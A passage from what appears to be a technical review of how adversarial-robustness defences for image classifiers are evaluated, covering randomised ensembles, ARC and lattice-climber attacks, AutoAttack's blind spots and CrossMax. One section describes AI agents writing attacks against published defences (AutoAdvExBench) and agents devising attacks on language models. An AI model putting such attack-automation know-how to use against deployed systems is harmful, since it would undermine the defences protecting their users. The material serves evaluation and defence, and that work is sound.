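Pinot and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. It mixes any deterministic classifier with a second one that does best against the best attack on the first. With most of the weight on the original, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the original alone. In their illustration, an attacker can succeed on 8 points against the original classifier and on 7 after adversarial training. Against an equal mixture, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work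 half the time, for an average of 6.5 successes.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, and it depends on the penalty and on exact best responses, which nobody can compute for a neural network. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later studied the game with randomisation on both sides. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues' *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* constructed data with more than two classes on which the best randomised classifier clearly beats the best deterministic one, unlike in the two-class case, and identified three conditions the data must meet for this to happen. So randomising can help in principle, but whether it helps a particular pair of trained networks has to be measured.

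### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a defence called boosted adversarial training, or BAT:

1. Train a first network adversarially, using 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031.
2. Make an adversarial example against it from every training image.
3. Train a second network in the ordinary way on those adversarial examples.
4. For each prediction, draw the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. (They chose these values by trying several.)

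The second network learns to classify images that fool the first, but nothing in its training protects it from attacks on itself.

On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under expected-loss PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was only three points lower. Pinot and colleagues followed much of the usual advice in their evaluation. They ran the attack for 100 steps, five times as many as in training, and checked that it had converged.

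The same results give reason to doubt the 55%, because a simpler attack should have lowered accuracy further. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network and runs PGD on the first alone. If the first is as robust as the single network, it classifies 42% of the attacked images correctly. Even if the second classifies all of them correctly, the mixture's accuracy is only $0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%$, which is lower than the 55% measured under the attack designed for the mixture.

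### A failure in two dimensions

The problem already appears in an ensemble that picks between two linear members with equal probability. The input starts at the origin, and the attacker can move it by $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, a vector of Euclidean length at most 1. Member 1's margin for the true class is $0.8 - \delta_1$ logits and member 2's is $0.8 - \delta_2$, so member $i$ misclassifies the input when $\delta_i$ exceeds 0.8.

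Fooling both members takes a move of length $0.8\sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$, which is over the limit. Fooling one takes only 0.8, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

At the origin the two members have equal losses, so the gradient of the average loss points along the diagonal. Expected-loss PGD follows it to the perturbation limit and stops at (0.71, 0.71), just short of both boundaries. Both members still classify the point correctly, so the tester records 100% accuracy.

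| Modification | Member 1's lead | Member 2's lead | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.371 | 100% |
| Diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.648 | 100% |
| One axis, (1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.585 | 50% |

PGD reaches the diagonal point from every start, and that point has the highest average loss of any allowed point, so more steps and more restarts change nothing. The gradients aren't masked. The problem is that the average cross-entropy loss is higher here when two members are uncertain than when one is wrong.

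The outcome depends on how steep the members' logits are. If both members had logits ten times as large, the point on the axis would have the higher average loss, and an attack from a random start could end there. The type of limit on the perturbation also matters. Under a per-pixel limit, the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount, so attacking one member doesn't restrict the attack on another that depends on different pixels. Two members conflict when fooling them requires moving the same pixels in opposite directions.

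### The inconsistency theorem

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved this weakness formally in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They call an attack consistent if, whenever every member classifies the original image correctly and some allowed modification would lower the expected accuracy, the attack finds such a modification. (Tramèr and colleagues used the same word for a property of losses.) This is a modest requirement, but expected-loss PGD does not meet it.

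The proof uses two linear members with exactly opposite weights. If $u$ is the movement along their common axis, one member has margin $b + u$ and the other has margin $b - u$. At $u = 0$ their gradients cancel, so an attack that starts there never moves, even though any allowed move of more than $b$ in either direction would fool one of them.

For a tester, this example is less worrying than the one with perpendicular members, where random starts don't help. Here the average loss is lowest at $u = 0$, so an attack from almost any random start moves away from that point and, given enough steps, fools a member. The example is still enough for the theorem, which needs only one failed attack.

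### How ARC searches

Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC (short for attacking randomised ensembles of classifiers), goes through the members one at a time and judges each candidate by expected accuracy instead of loss. For linear members with two classes it makes a single pass:

1. Start from the unmodified image and order the members by their probability of being drawn, most likely first.
2. For the next member, find the direction $g$ of the shortest path from the original image to that member's decision boundary, and the length ζ of that path.
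3. Push the current modification δ towards that boundary and rescale the result to the full length ε:

$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\|\delta + \beta g\|}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon\, d}{\varepsilon - \zeta} + \rho.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the image as modified so far to the boundary, and ρ is a small positive constant. For the first member, the candidate is $\varepsilon g$. If a later member's boundary is out of reach (ζ ≥ ε), ARC uses a fixed β.

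4. Calculate the expected accuracy at the candidate. Keep the candidate if accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go on to the next member.

In the two-dimensional example, ARC first moves to (1, 0), which fools member 1 and lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. For member 2, both ζ and $d$ are 0.8, so with ρ = 0.05 the push is β = 4.05 and the candidate is (0.24, 0.97). This candidate fools member 2, but member 1 now classifies correctly again. The expected accuracy therefore stays at 50%, which is the correct worst-case value.

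Neural networks have curved boundaries and usually more than two classes, so ARC repeats the pass many times in small steps. Before each step, it approximates the member by a linear function around the current image and picks the wrong class whose boundary looks nearest. Under a per-pixel limit, the estimated distance to a boundary is the true class's score minus the wrong class's score, divided by the sum of the absolute values of that difference's gradient. With many classes this takes a lot of computation, so ARC has the option of checking only the few wrong classes with the highest scores. On CIFAR-100, checking four wrong classes instead of all 99 cut the running time from 50 minutes to under 4 minutes and barely changed the measured accuracy (17.5% instead of 17.3%).

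Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear members with two classes. If an allowed modification fools a member, that member's boundary must be closer than ε to the input. When ARC reaches this member, either it has already lowered the expected accuracy or the choice of β guarantees that the next candidate will lower it. Step 4 then prevents the expected accuracy from rising again.

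The guarantee does not cover neural networks, and even for linear members it ensures only that accuracy will drop below 100%, without specifying how far. The example shows this limit if its boundaries move from 0.8 to 0.7, a small change that reverses which attack is right. The diagonal point (0.71, 0.71) now fools both members, so the true accuracy is 0%, and expected-loss PGD finds this. ARC's single pass goes to (1, 0), then tries (0.39, 0.92), and finishes at 50%.

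### What ARC found

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT ensembles with five network designs on CIFAR-10, and with one design each on three other datasets. They chose the draw probabilities that looked best under expected-loss PGD, which put about 0.9 on the first network. Both attacks ran for the same number of steps. For the small ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, the results were:

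| Defence | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single adversarially trained network | PGD | 45.7% |
| Single adversarially trained network | ARC | 42.4% |
| BAT ensemble | Expected-loss PGD | 61.1% |
| BAT ensemble | ARC | 40.7% |

The ensemble's apparent 15-point gain over the single network became a five-point loss, but that loss compares results under two different attacks. When ARC attacks both, the ensemble is only 1.7 points behind, which suggests that the second network adds no robustness and may slightly reduce it. On the other four designs, ARC lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 14 to 15 points compared with expected-loss PGD. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) independently reported defeating BAT.

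A tester could have refuted the 61.1% figure without using ARC. PGD fools the first network on 54.3% of the images and the second on all of them. If the attacker fools the first network on that 54.3%, expected accuracy on those images is at most 10%. Fooling the second network on the rest leaves at most 90% there. Expected accuracy over all the images is therefore at most $0.543 \times 10\% + 0.457 \times 90\% = 46.5\%$. Dbouk and Shanbhag also found that plain PGD on the first network alone beat expected-loss PGD whenever the ensemble picked the first network with probability 0.8 or more.

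The same calculation shows that ARC's figures can also be too high. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the BAT ensemble had 52.0% accuracy under ARC, compared with 49.0% for its first network. The second network again had 0% accuracy under attack. The ensemble picks the first network with probability 0.9, so attacking whichever member is vulnerable on each image would leave at most about 49% accuracy. ARC must therefore have missed some successful modifications.

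Random restarts made expected-loss PGD look weaker against the ResNet-20 ensemble. The attack left 61.1% accuracy when it started from the original image, 62.8% from a random start, and 62.95% after ten restarts. The restart procedure kept the point with the highest expected loss for each image, and in the two-dimensional example that is the point where no member errs. A more thorough search finds such points more reliably. If the tester had kept the restart with the lowest expected accuracy, adding restarts could never have raised the figure. Such a rise is therefore direct evidence that a higher expected loss doesn't always mean a higher expected error.

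The problem also occurs outside BAT. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomised ensemble from three networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with DVERGE, picking each with equal probability. Each member correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial images made against another member, but almost none of those made against itself. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the ensemble was 43.4% accurate under expected-loss PGD, about the same as a single adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% accurate under ARC.

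An attack aimed at only one DVERGE member would leave accuracy at about 58%, since the other two would usually be right. ARC lowered it to 14.9%, which required fooling about 2.6 of the three members on average. Modifications that fool several members at once were therefore common, despite the low transfer rates.

Researchers still publish randomised ensembles without any such test. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026), for example, evaluates its ensemble on synthetic data by the number of queries a black-box attacker needs.

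### When drawing at random helps

After breaking BAT, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a randomised ensemble is worth having. With two members, every test image belongs to one of five groups:

| What the attacker can do within the limit | Share of images | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but never both with the same modification | $p_1$ | $\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$ |
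| Fool both with one modification | $p_2$ | 1 |
| Fool only member 1 | $p_3$ | $\alpha_1$ |
| Fool only member 2 | $p_4$ | $\alpha_2$ |
| Fool neither | $p_5$ | 0 |

The members' own error rates under the best attack are $\eta_1 = p_1 + p_2 + p_3$ and $\eta_2 = p_1 + p_2 + p_4$. With equal draws, the ensemble's error rate is

$$\frac{p_1}{2} + p_2 + \frac{p_3}{2} + \frac{p_4}{2} = \frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p_1}{2}.$$

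This is lower than the better member's error rate exactly when $p_1 > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. Equal draws are then the best choice; otherwise, the defender does at least as well by always using the better member. The result holds for any kind of classifier and any number of classes.

The perpendicular example belongs entirely to the first group, with $p_1 = 1$ and both error rates equal to 1, so randomising raises accuracy from 0% to 50%. BAT is at the other extreme. Its second network fails on every image under attack, so $\eta_2 = 1$, while the first network of the ResNet-20 version has an error rate of about 0.58 under ARC. The condition then requires $p_1$ to exceed 0.42, so for nearly three quarters of the images on which the attacker can fool the first network, there must be no modification that fools both.

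The theory also implies that drawing one member 90% of the time and the other 10% can never be the single best mixture of two members. An evaluation that finds such a mixture, as the BAT evaluations did, must have measured some of the error rates wrongly.

For $M$ members with error rates sorted from lowest to highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that

$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta(\alpha) \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

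The upper bound means a randomised ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. An ensemble that averages logits lacks this guarantee, because one fooled member with very large logits can outweigh all the correct members, and the fooled member may differ from image to image. The lower bound can be reached only if the members rarely share weaknesses. Five members with error rates of 58% could in theory reach 11.6%, but networks of this size misclassify about a quarter of the unmodified images, so real ensembles stay far above that.

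### BARRE

The condition calls for members that are about equally robust and have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed their training method, BARRE (a boosting algorithm for robust randomised ensembles), to produce such members. It first trains one network with ordinary adversarial training. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole randomised ensemble, including the new member, while the earlier members stay fixed. The method periodically recalculates the draw probabilities by attacking the ensemble on the training images and moving probability away from the members that fail most.

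Including the new member in the attack is the main difference from BAT, whose second network never had to resist an attack on itself.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ARC as the attack, all of the randomised ensembles improved on one network:

| Training | Members | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 1 | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial training, independent networks | 5 | 73.9% | 45.8% |
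| MRBoost, the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| BARRE | 5 | 76.3% | 47.4% |

Most of BARRE's gain comes from having several robust networks to draw from, since independent adversarial training already provides 3.8 of the 5.4 points. The networks' weaknesses still overlap heavily. With two members, BARRE reached 44.4%, 2.4 points above the single network. If the second member was about as robust as the first, the formula above implies that the attacker can fool either member but not both at once on only about 5% of the images.

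The stronger argument for BARRE is that it needs less computation per image. MRBoost, which was designed for a deterministic ensemble, reached 46.3% with four ResNet-20 members, compared with 46.4% for BARRE, which picks one of its four members at random. MRBoost runs all four networks on every image and BARRE runs only one, although both must store all four.

### A later attack on the same ensembles

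The example with boundaries at 0.7 shows that ARC can be improved. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre designed their lattice climber attack to combine the strengths of ARC and expected-loss PGD. The attack keeps a pool of members that it has already fooled and tries to add one more at a time. For each attempt, it runs PGD to lower the average of $\max(\text{lead}, 0)$ over the pool, including the candidate, where a member's lead is its score for the true class minus its highest score for a wrong class. Members that are already wrong contribute zero, so PGD targets only those that are still right. With linear members and two classes, the attack adds the candidate only if a single modification fools the whole pool. With neural networks, it instead keeps any modification that raises the expected error and resets the pool to the members which that modification fools.

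In the two-dimensional example, this gives the right answer at both distances, 50% at 0.8 and 0% at 0.7. For linear members with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the attack ends with a set of fooled members such that no allowed modification fools all of them and another member too. The members of a different set might still have a higher total probability of being picked. Finding the set with the highest total is NP-hard even for linear members, so an efficient attack probably can't guarantee finding it.

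They compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.03, and gave the older attacks more steps to compensate for the new one's heavier computation per step. The table shows the expected accuracy that each attack left:

| Randomised ensemble | Expected-loss PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE, 3 members | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| GAL, 8 members | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training, 5 members | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
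| BARRE, 5 members | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

The DVERGE ensemble has almost no robustness left. On the GAL ensemble, the order of the attacks is reversed, and the one with the weakest theoretical justification is by far the strongest. No single attack is reliable across these ensembles, so a tester should run all three and keep, for each image, the modification that gives the lowest expected accuracy.

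BARRE lost about four points to the new attack but didn't collapse as BAT had. It also did better than the five adversarially trained networks under every attack. Those networks came from a different research group's code, so BARRE's 3.4-point lead under the strongest attack may be partly due to other differences in training.

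## What automated attacks catch and miss

ARC, the lattice climber and MORA all require testers to know what kind of ensemble they are attacking. Most evaluations rely instead on AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines were getting their evaluations wrong. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

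### The four attacks

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one edge of the allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. The attack therefore explores the whole allowed range before refining the best result.

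One version of Auto-PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, and another uses the DLR loss and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn. The choice of loss matters more than the automatic step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the most successful fixed setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% across 43 models, and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, even without aiming at particular classes. Aiming can lower accuracy much further, as it did on one CIFAR-10 defence, where accuracy under the DLR attack fell from 48.4% to 35.9%.

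The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and succeeds if that change is within the perturbation limit. Like the boundary-following attack used against ADP, it approximates the decision boundary as flat. It still needs gradients, but only of the logits, so it avoids the rounding problems of the cross-entropy loss.

Square, the fourth attack, is a black-box method. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if the classifier's output scores move towards an error. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Since Square never computes a gradient, a masked gradient can't misdirect its search.

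AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of the four attacks fools the model on it. These results from Croce and Hein's tests show why the suite needs more than one kind of attack:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-centre loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
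| Mądry and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

The first defence is the one whose top logit is about 200 above the others. The cross-entropy attack fails almost completely, as the rounding argument predicts, while the DLR attack reduces accuracy to zero. The second defence keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch signals on and off. FAB fooled it on none of the images it had originally classified correctly, and Square was the most effective attack. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point and Square is weaker, which is the usual pattern when gradients are informative.

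### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. It measured lower accuracy than the papers reported on 48 of them, by more than 10 points on 13 and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, its accuracy figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. So an attack that isn't tailored to any particular defence would have improved nearly all of these evaluations.

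No single attack in the suite was that dependable. The cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy below the reported figure on only 21 of the 49 models, and in its worst case it left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the other attacks did. For the other attacks, the largest gaps were 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR attack, which was the most reliable.

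Croce and Hein had to change their attacks for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and altered Square to accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the model. They left out FAB for most of these defences because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily reverse the misclassification. Accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine comparisons, by more than 10 points in seven. The gradient attacks caused nearly all of the drop. Square, where they ran it, left accuracy between 73% and 90%.

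The published package has a standard version with all four attacks and a random version with only the two kinds of Auto-PGD, using averaged gradients. Square had contributed little on randomised models, so leaving it out looked harmless. Since September 2021 the package has also included automatic checks for models on which the standard version may be inadequate, according to the copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms.

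### A front end that hides the gradient

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a model that defeats most of this suite. They took an ordinary trained classifier, froze its weights, and placed a small denoising network in front of it. They trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the training images. The learning rate was around one millionth, so the denoiser barely changed the images.

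On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the results were:

| Attack | Classifier alone | With the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75% |
| Square | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from outputs | 3% | 5% |
| PGD with BPDA | not needed | 0% |

The BPDA attack, which skipped the denoiser when computing gradients, took only ten steps. All the apparent robustness came from the denoiser, which an attacker could ignore. Square reached nearly the same result without using any information about the denoiser.

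Nothing in the denoiser's design suggests masking. It has no rounding, no randomness and no very long chain of computations. It even has a skip connection, which carries the image directly to the output and normally helps gradients pass through a network. Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical errors and attribute the effect to masking learned in training, but they don't explain how such brief training produces it. The recipe produced the effect every time on three datasets and several kinds of classifier. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the ResNet-18 version had 68% accuracy under PGD and 0% under BPDA.

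A tester who ran the full standard AutoAttack on the single model would have reached the right conclusion, because the suite includes Square to handle this case.

### Drawing among three such models

Boytsov and colleagues then trained three of these models and drew one at random for each prediction. Accuracy under the Square attack rose from 1% to 74%. Three ResNet-18 networks without denoisers kept 76%, so the denoisers contributed little to the gain.

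Square fails because it compares scores from one query to the next, and the differences between members are much larger than the effect of a proposed change. Suppose the members' losses on the current image are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and a change would raise all three by 0.02. If the attack measured the current image on the third member and the changed image on the first, the measured loss would fall from 0.6 to 0.12, and the attack would reject a useful change. If the draws were reversed, it would accept even a change that lowered the loss on every member by 0.02.

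Averaging over 20 draws, as Croce and Hein did, may not be enough. In this example, the difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 0.07, more than three times the effect the attack needs to detect. With only three members, though, a tester who has the weights can run all three on every candidate and compare exact averages, which removes the noise but triples the computation per query.

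AutoAttack judges whether an attack on an image has worked from a single evaluation, a related weakness that Buntender points out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the package released with a 2025 conference paper. AutoAttack can therefore count a chance misclassification as a successful attack and stop too early. Counting the attack's own successes then gives an accuracy that is too low, while running the saved images again gives one that is too high.

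The package warns users when it detects a randomised model and suggests the random version, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The random version doesn't help here anyway, because averaging gradients over many draws cancels only the noise from the draws, and the average of three misleading gradients is usually misleading too. Boytsov and colleagues went further than the package suggests by running the random version and then Square. Together these attacks left the three-model ensemble with 70% accuracy, compared with 3% under BPDA.

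The most extreme results came from classifiers that were adversarially trained before the denoiser was added. The table shows the accuracy of the three-model ensembles on 500 CIFAR-10 images, always attacked at 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under a transfer attack, with images made by running Auto-PGD on the classifier without its denoiser.

| Limit in adversarial training | No attack | Random version of AutoAttack | Square added | Transfer attack |
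|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

In the top row, robust accuracy is 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under a fairly simple adaptive attack. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 99% confidence intervals are only 2.5 and 3.6 points either way. The 90.8% would have been almost 20 points above the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time, although RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models. The 18.2% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

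Random draws also remove one of the usual signs that an attack is failing. For a single model with the 2/255 classifier, the gradient attacks left accuracy at 92.4% and adding Square lowered it to 41.0%, so a black-box attack did far better than the white-box ones. For the ensemble, adding Square lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated tester that screens models before attacking them, checks for a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results. With Square as the black-box attack, that check would flag the single model and pass the ensemble. Other checks can still work. For example, the models with denoisers kept some accuracy even with no limit on the perturbation, which is a sure sign that the attack is failing.

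### A control without front ends

Boytsov and colleagues ran a control because random draws alone might have been enough to defeat AutoAttack. They first found that ordinary PGD broke plain ensembles of three networks with the same design, cutting accuracy to 2% for ResNet-18, because an adversarial example for one member usually fooled the others. To make the attack harder, they then combined three different designs (a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer), all adversarially trained and without denoisers.

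| Limit in adversarial training | Members attacked separately with PGD, average | Ensemble under PGD | Ensemble under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Ordinary PGD overstated accuracy here because each step followed the gradient of whichever member was drawn. AutoAttack got close to the lowest possible value. The ensemble's expected accuracy can't fall below the average of its members' worst-case accuracies, because an attacker who needs one image for the whole ensemble can't do better than one who may use a different image for each member. AutoAttack's figures are slightly below the averages measured with PGD, possibly because PGD missed some errors on the separate members or because AutoAttack counted some lucky draws as successes. With 500 images, part of the difference may also be chance.

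AutoAttack can handle random draws by averaging over them if the gradients are good, and it can handle masked gradients with the Square attack if the model is deterministic. The ensembles with denoisers have both random draws and masked gradients, and nothing in the suite handles the two together. Many randomised defences could have the same combination without their designers knowing it. Boytsov and colleagues say that they had themselves applied AutoAttack to a randomised defence without realising that the attack could fail.

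### The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated

Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. One reason was that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences they re-tested. Another was that AutoAttack, which had been tested on four of the same defences, only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial images. They also proposed an informal "no-free-lunch" principle, that for any attack someone can build a defence which stops it and still isn't robust.

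The denoiser ensemble is a good example of this principle, and nobody had to design it with AutoAttack in mind. But the principle covers only attacks fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out an automatic procedure that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it, roughly as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

Hand-tuning doesn't always produce the stronger attack, either. One of their targets was ME-Net, the image-reconstruction defence, which they attacked with BPDA and gradients averaged over 40 random draws. That left 15% accuracy with ordinary training and 32% with adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack left 18.2% and 26.3%, respectively. AutoAttack therefore seems to have found more errors than the experts' attack on the adversarially trained version, although the trained networks may not have been identical and AutoAttack's figures come from only 1,000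 images.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how people and algorithms came to share the work of attacking image models. Simple algorithms such as PGD find adversarial examples far better than a person could, but the strongest adaptive attacks came from a person writing code and then running it, and the writing had not yet been automated.

### AI agents as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) turned that into a benchmark for language models, *AutoAdvExBench*. They started from 612,495 research papers and filtered them down to 211 that proposed reasonably distinct defences and had published code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours. The 46 papers whose code did run gave 51 implementations. Another 24 came from a course on evaluating robustness, whose teachers had rewritten known defences to be as easy to analyse as possible.

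An agent gets the defence's source code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of those images within the limit, using any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built one that works through four tasks in order. For the 51 real implementations, the best single model in their first tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

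| Task | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Get a single-step FGSM attack to work | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful multi-step attack | 11 |

Much of the loss came from awkward software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. With randomised defences, the agent sometimes had a correct copy of the defence but didn't recognise it, because two runs gave slightly different outputs.

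The failures most relevant to the 2020 claim came later in the sequence. Some agents produced a gradient that was nonzero but useless. One, for example, wrapped the difficult part of a defence in a custom function whose gradient came from the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps in the gradient's direction, but it never found the right fix. Its 11 successes, or 21% of the real implementations, therefore depended more on getting old research code to run than on the kind of diagnosis Tramèr and colleagues had in mind.

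The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An ensemble of the strongest agents tested broke 37%. On the simplified course exercises, the two Claude models scored almost the same, 79% and 75%, so most of the progress was in handling real code. These models are now more than a year old, so 37% is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

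The scores also need care because breaking a defence under the benchmark's rule doesn't necessarily refute its published figure. One adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests had 86.1% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 46.2%, which AutoAttack lowered to 41.5%. It would count as broken because 41.5% is less than half of 86.1%, even though the reported figure was off by less than five points. No attack can break a network whose worst-case accuracy is more than half its clean accuracy, so if the benchmark contains any such defences, even a perfect attacker would score below 100%.

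Some of the defences also have published attacks that a model could have seen in training. In early 2025 this made little difference, since agents did hardly any better even when given the earlier attack paper. A more capable agent could use that paper, so high scores on old defences will be weaker evidence of how it would do on a new one.

Agents have since devised new attacks as well as getting known ones to run. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help developed algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing defences.

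The 2020 claim still holds for fixed suites, as the denoiser ensemble clearly demonstrates, but it no longer seems true of every kind of automation. Agents can already write working attacks for particular published defences. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

At that price, it makes sense to run an agent alongside AutoAttack and keep the worst result for each image. A tester should still read the agent's log before trusting a high accuracy score. If the agent returns the 1,000 images unaltered, accuracy averages 85.8% across the benchmark, so an agent that never got the code to run can make a defence look robust.

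## Checking the attack itself: the re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A faulty attack usually makes a defence look too robust, but an attack that exceeds the perturbation limit can make it look too weak. Both errors occurred with the defence that uses the CrossMax combining rule. Ensemble Everything Everywhere reported up to 78% robust accuracy for it on CIFAR-10. The first re-test brought a smaller version of the defence down to 4%, but it had changed some images by far more than the limit. The corrected figure is 10.9%.

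### Noisy copies, many layers and CrossMax

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a defence inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so sees an object many times, in slightly different positions and with different amounts of blur. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the smaller copies to full size and stacks all four into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.

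The members of the ensemble are layers of a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer, so every layer makes its own prediction. When they altered images to fool the final layer, most of the earlier layers still recognised the original class. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly fooled layers of similar depth. As with DVERGE, this is evidence about how attacks transfer between members, but an attacker who knows the defence can target all the layers together.

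CrossMax combines the layers' scores in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it, so that every class has a best value of 0.
3. For each class, return the third-highest value among the layers. (For an ensemble of equally good networks, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median instead.)

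Suppose five layers score a picture of a cat, and an attacker has badly fooled the fifth. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and ship:

| Layer | Raw scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 0 | 0, −3, −6 | 0, −3, −2 |
| 3 | 7, 5, 0 | 0, −2, −7 | 0, −2, −3 |
| 4 | 9, 5, 1 | 0, −4, −8 | 0, −4, −4 |
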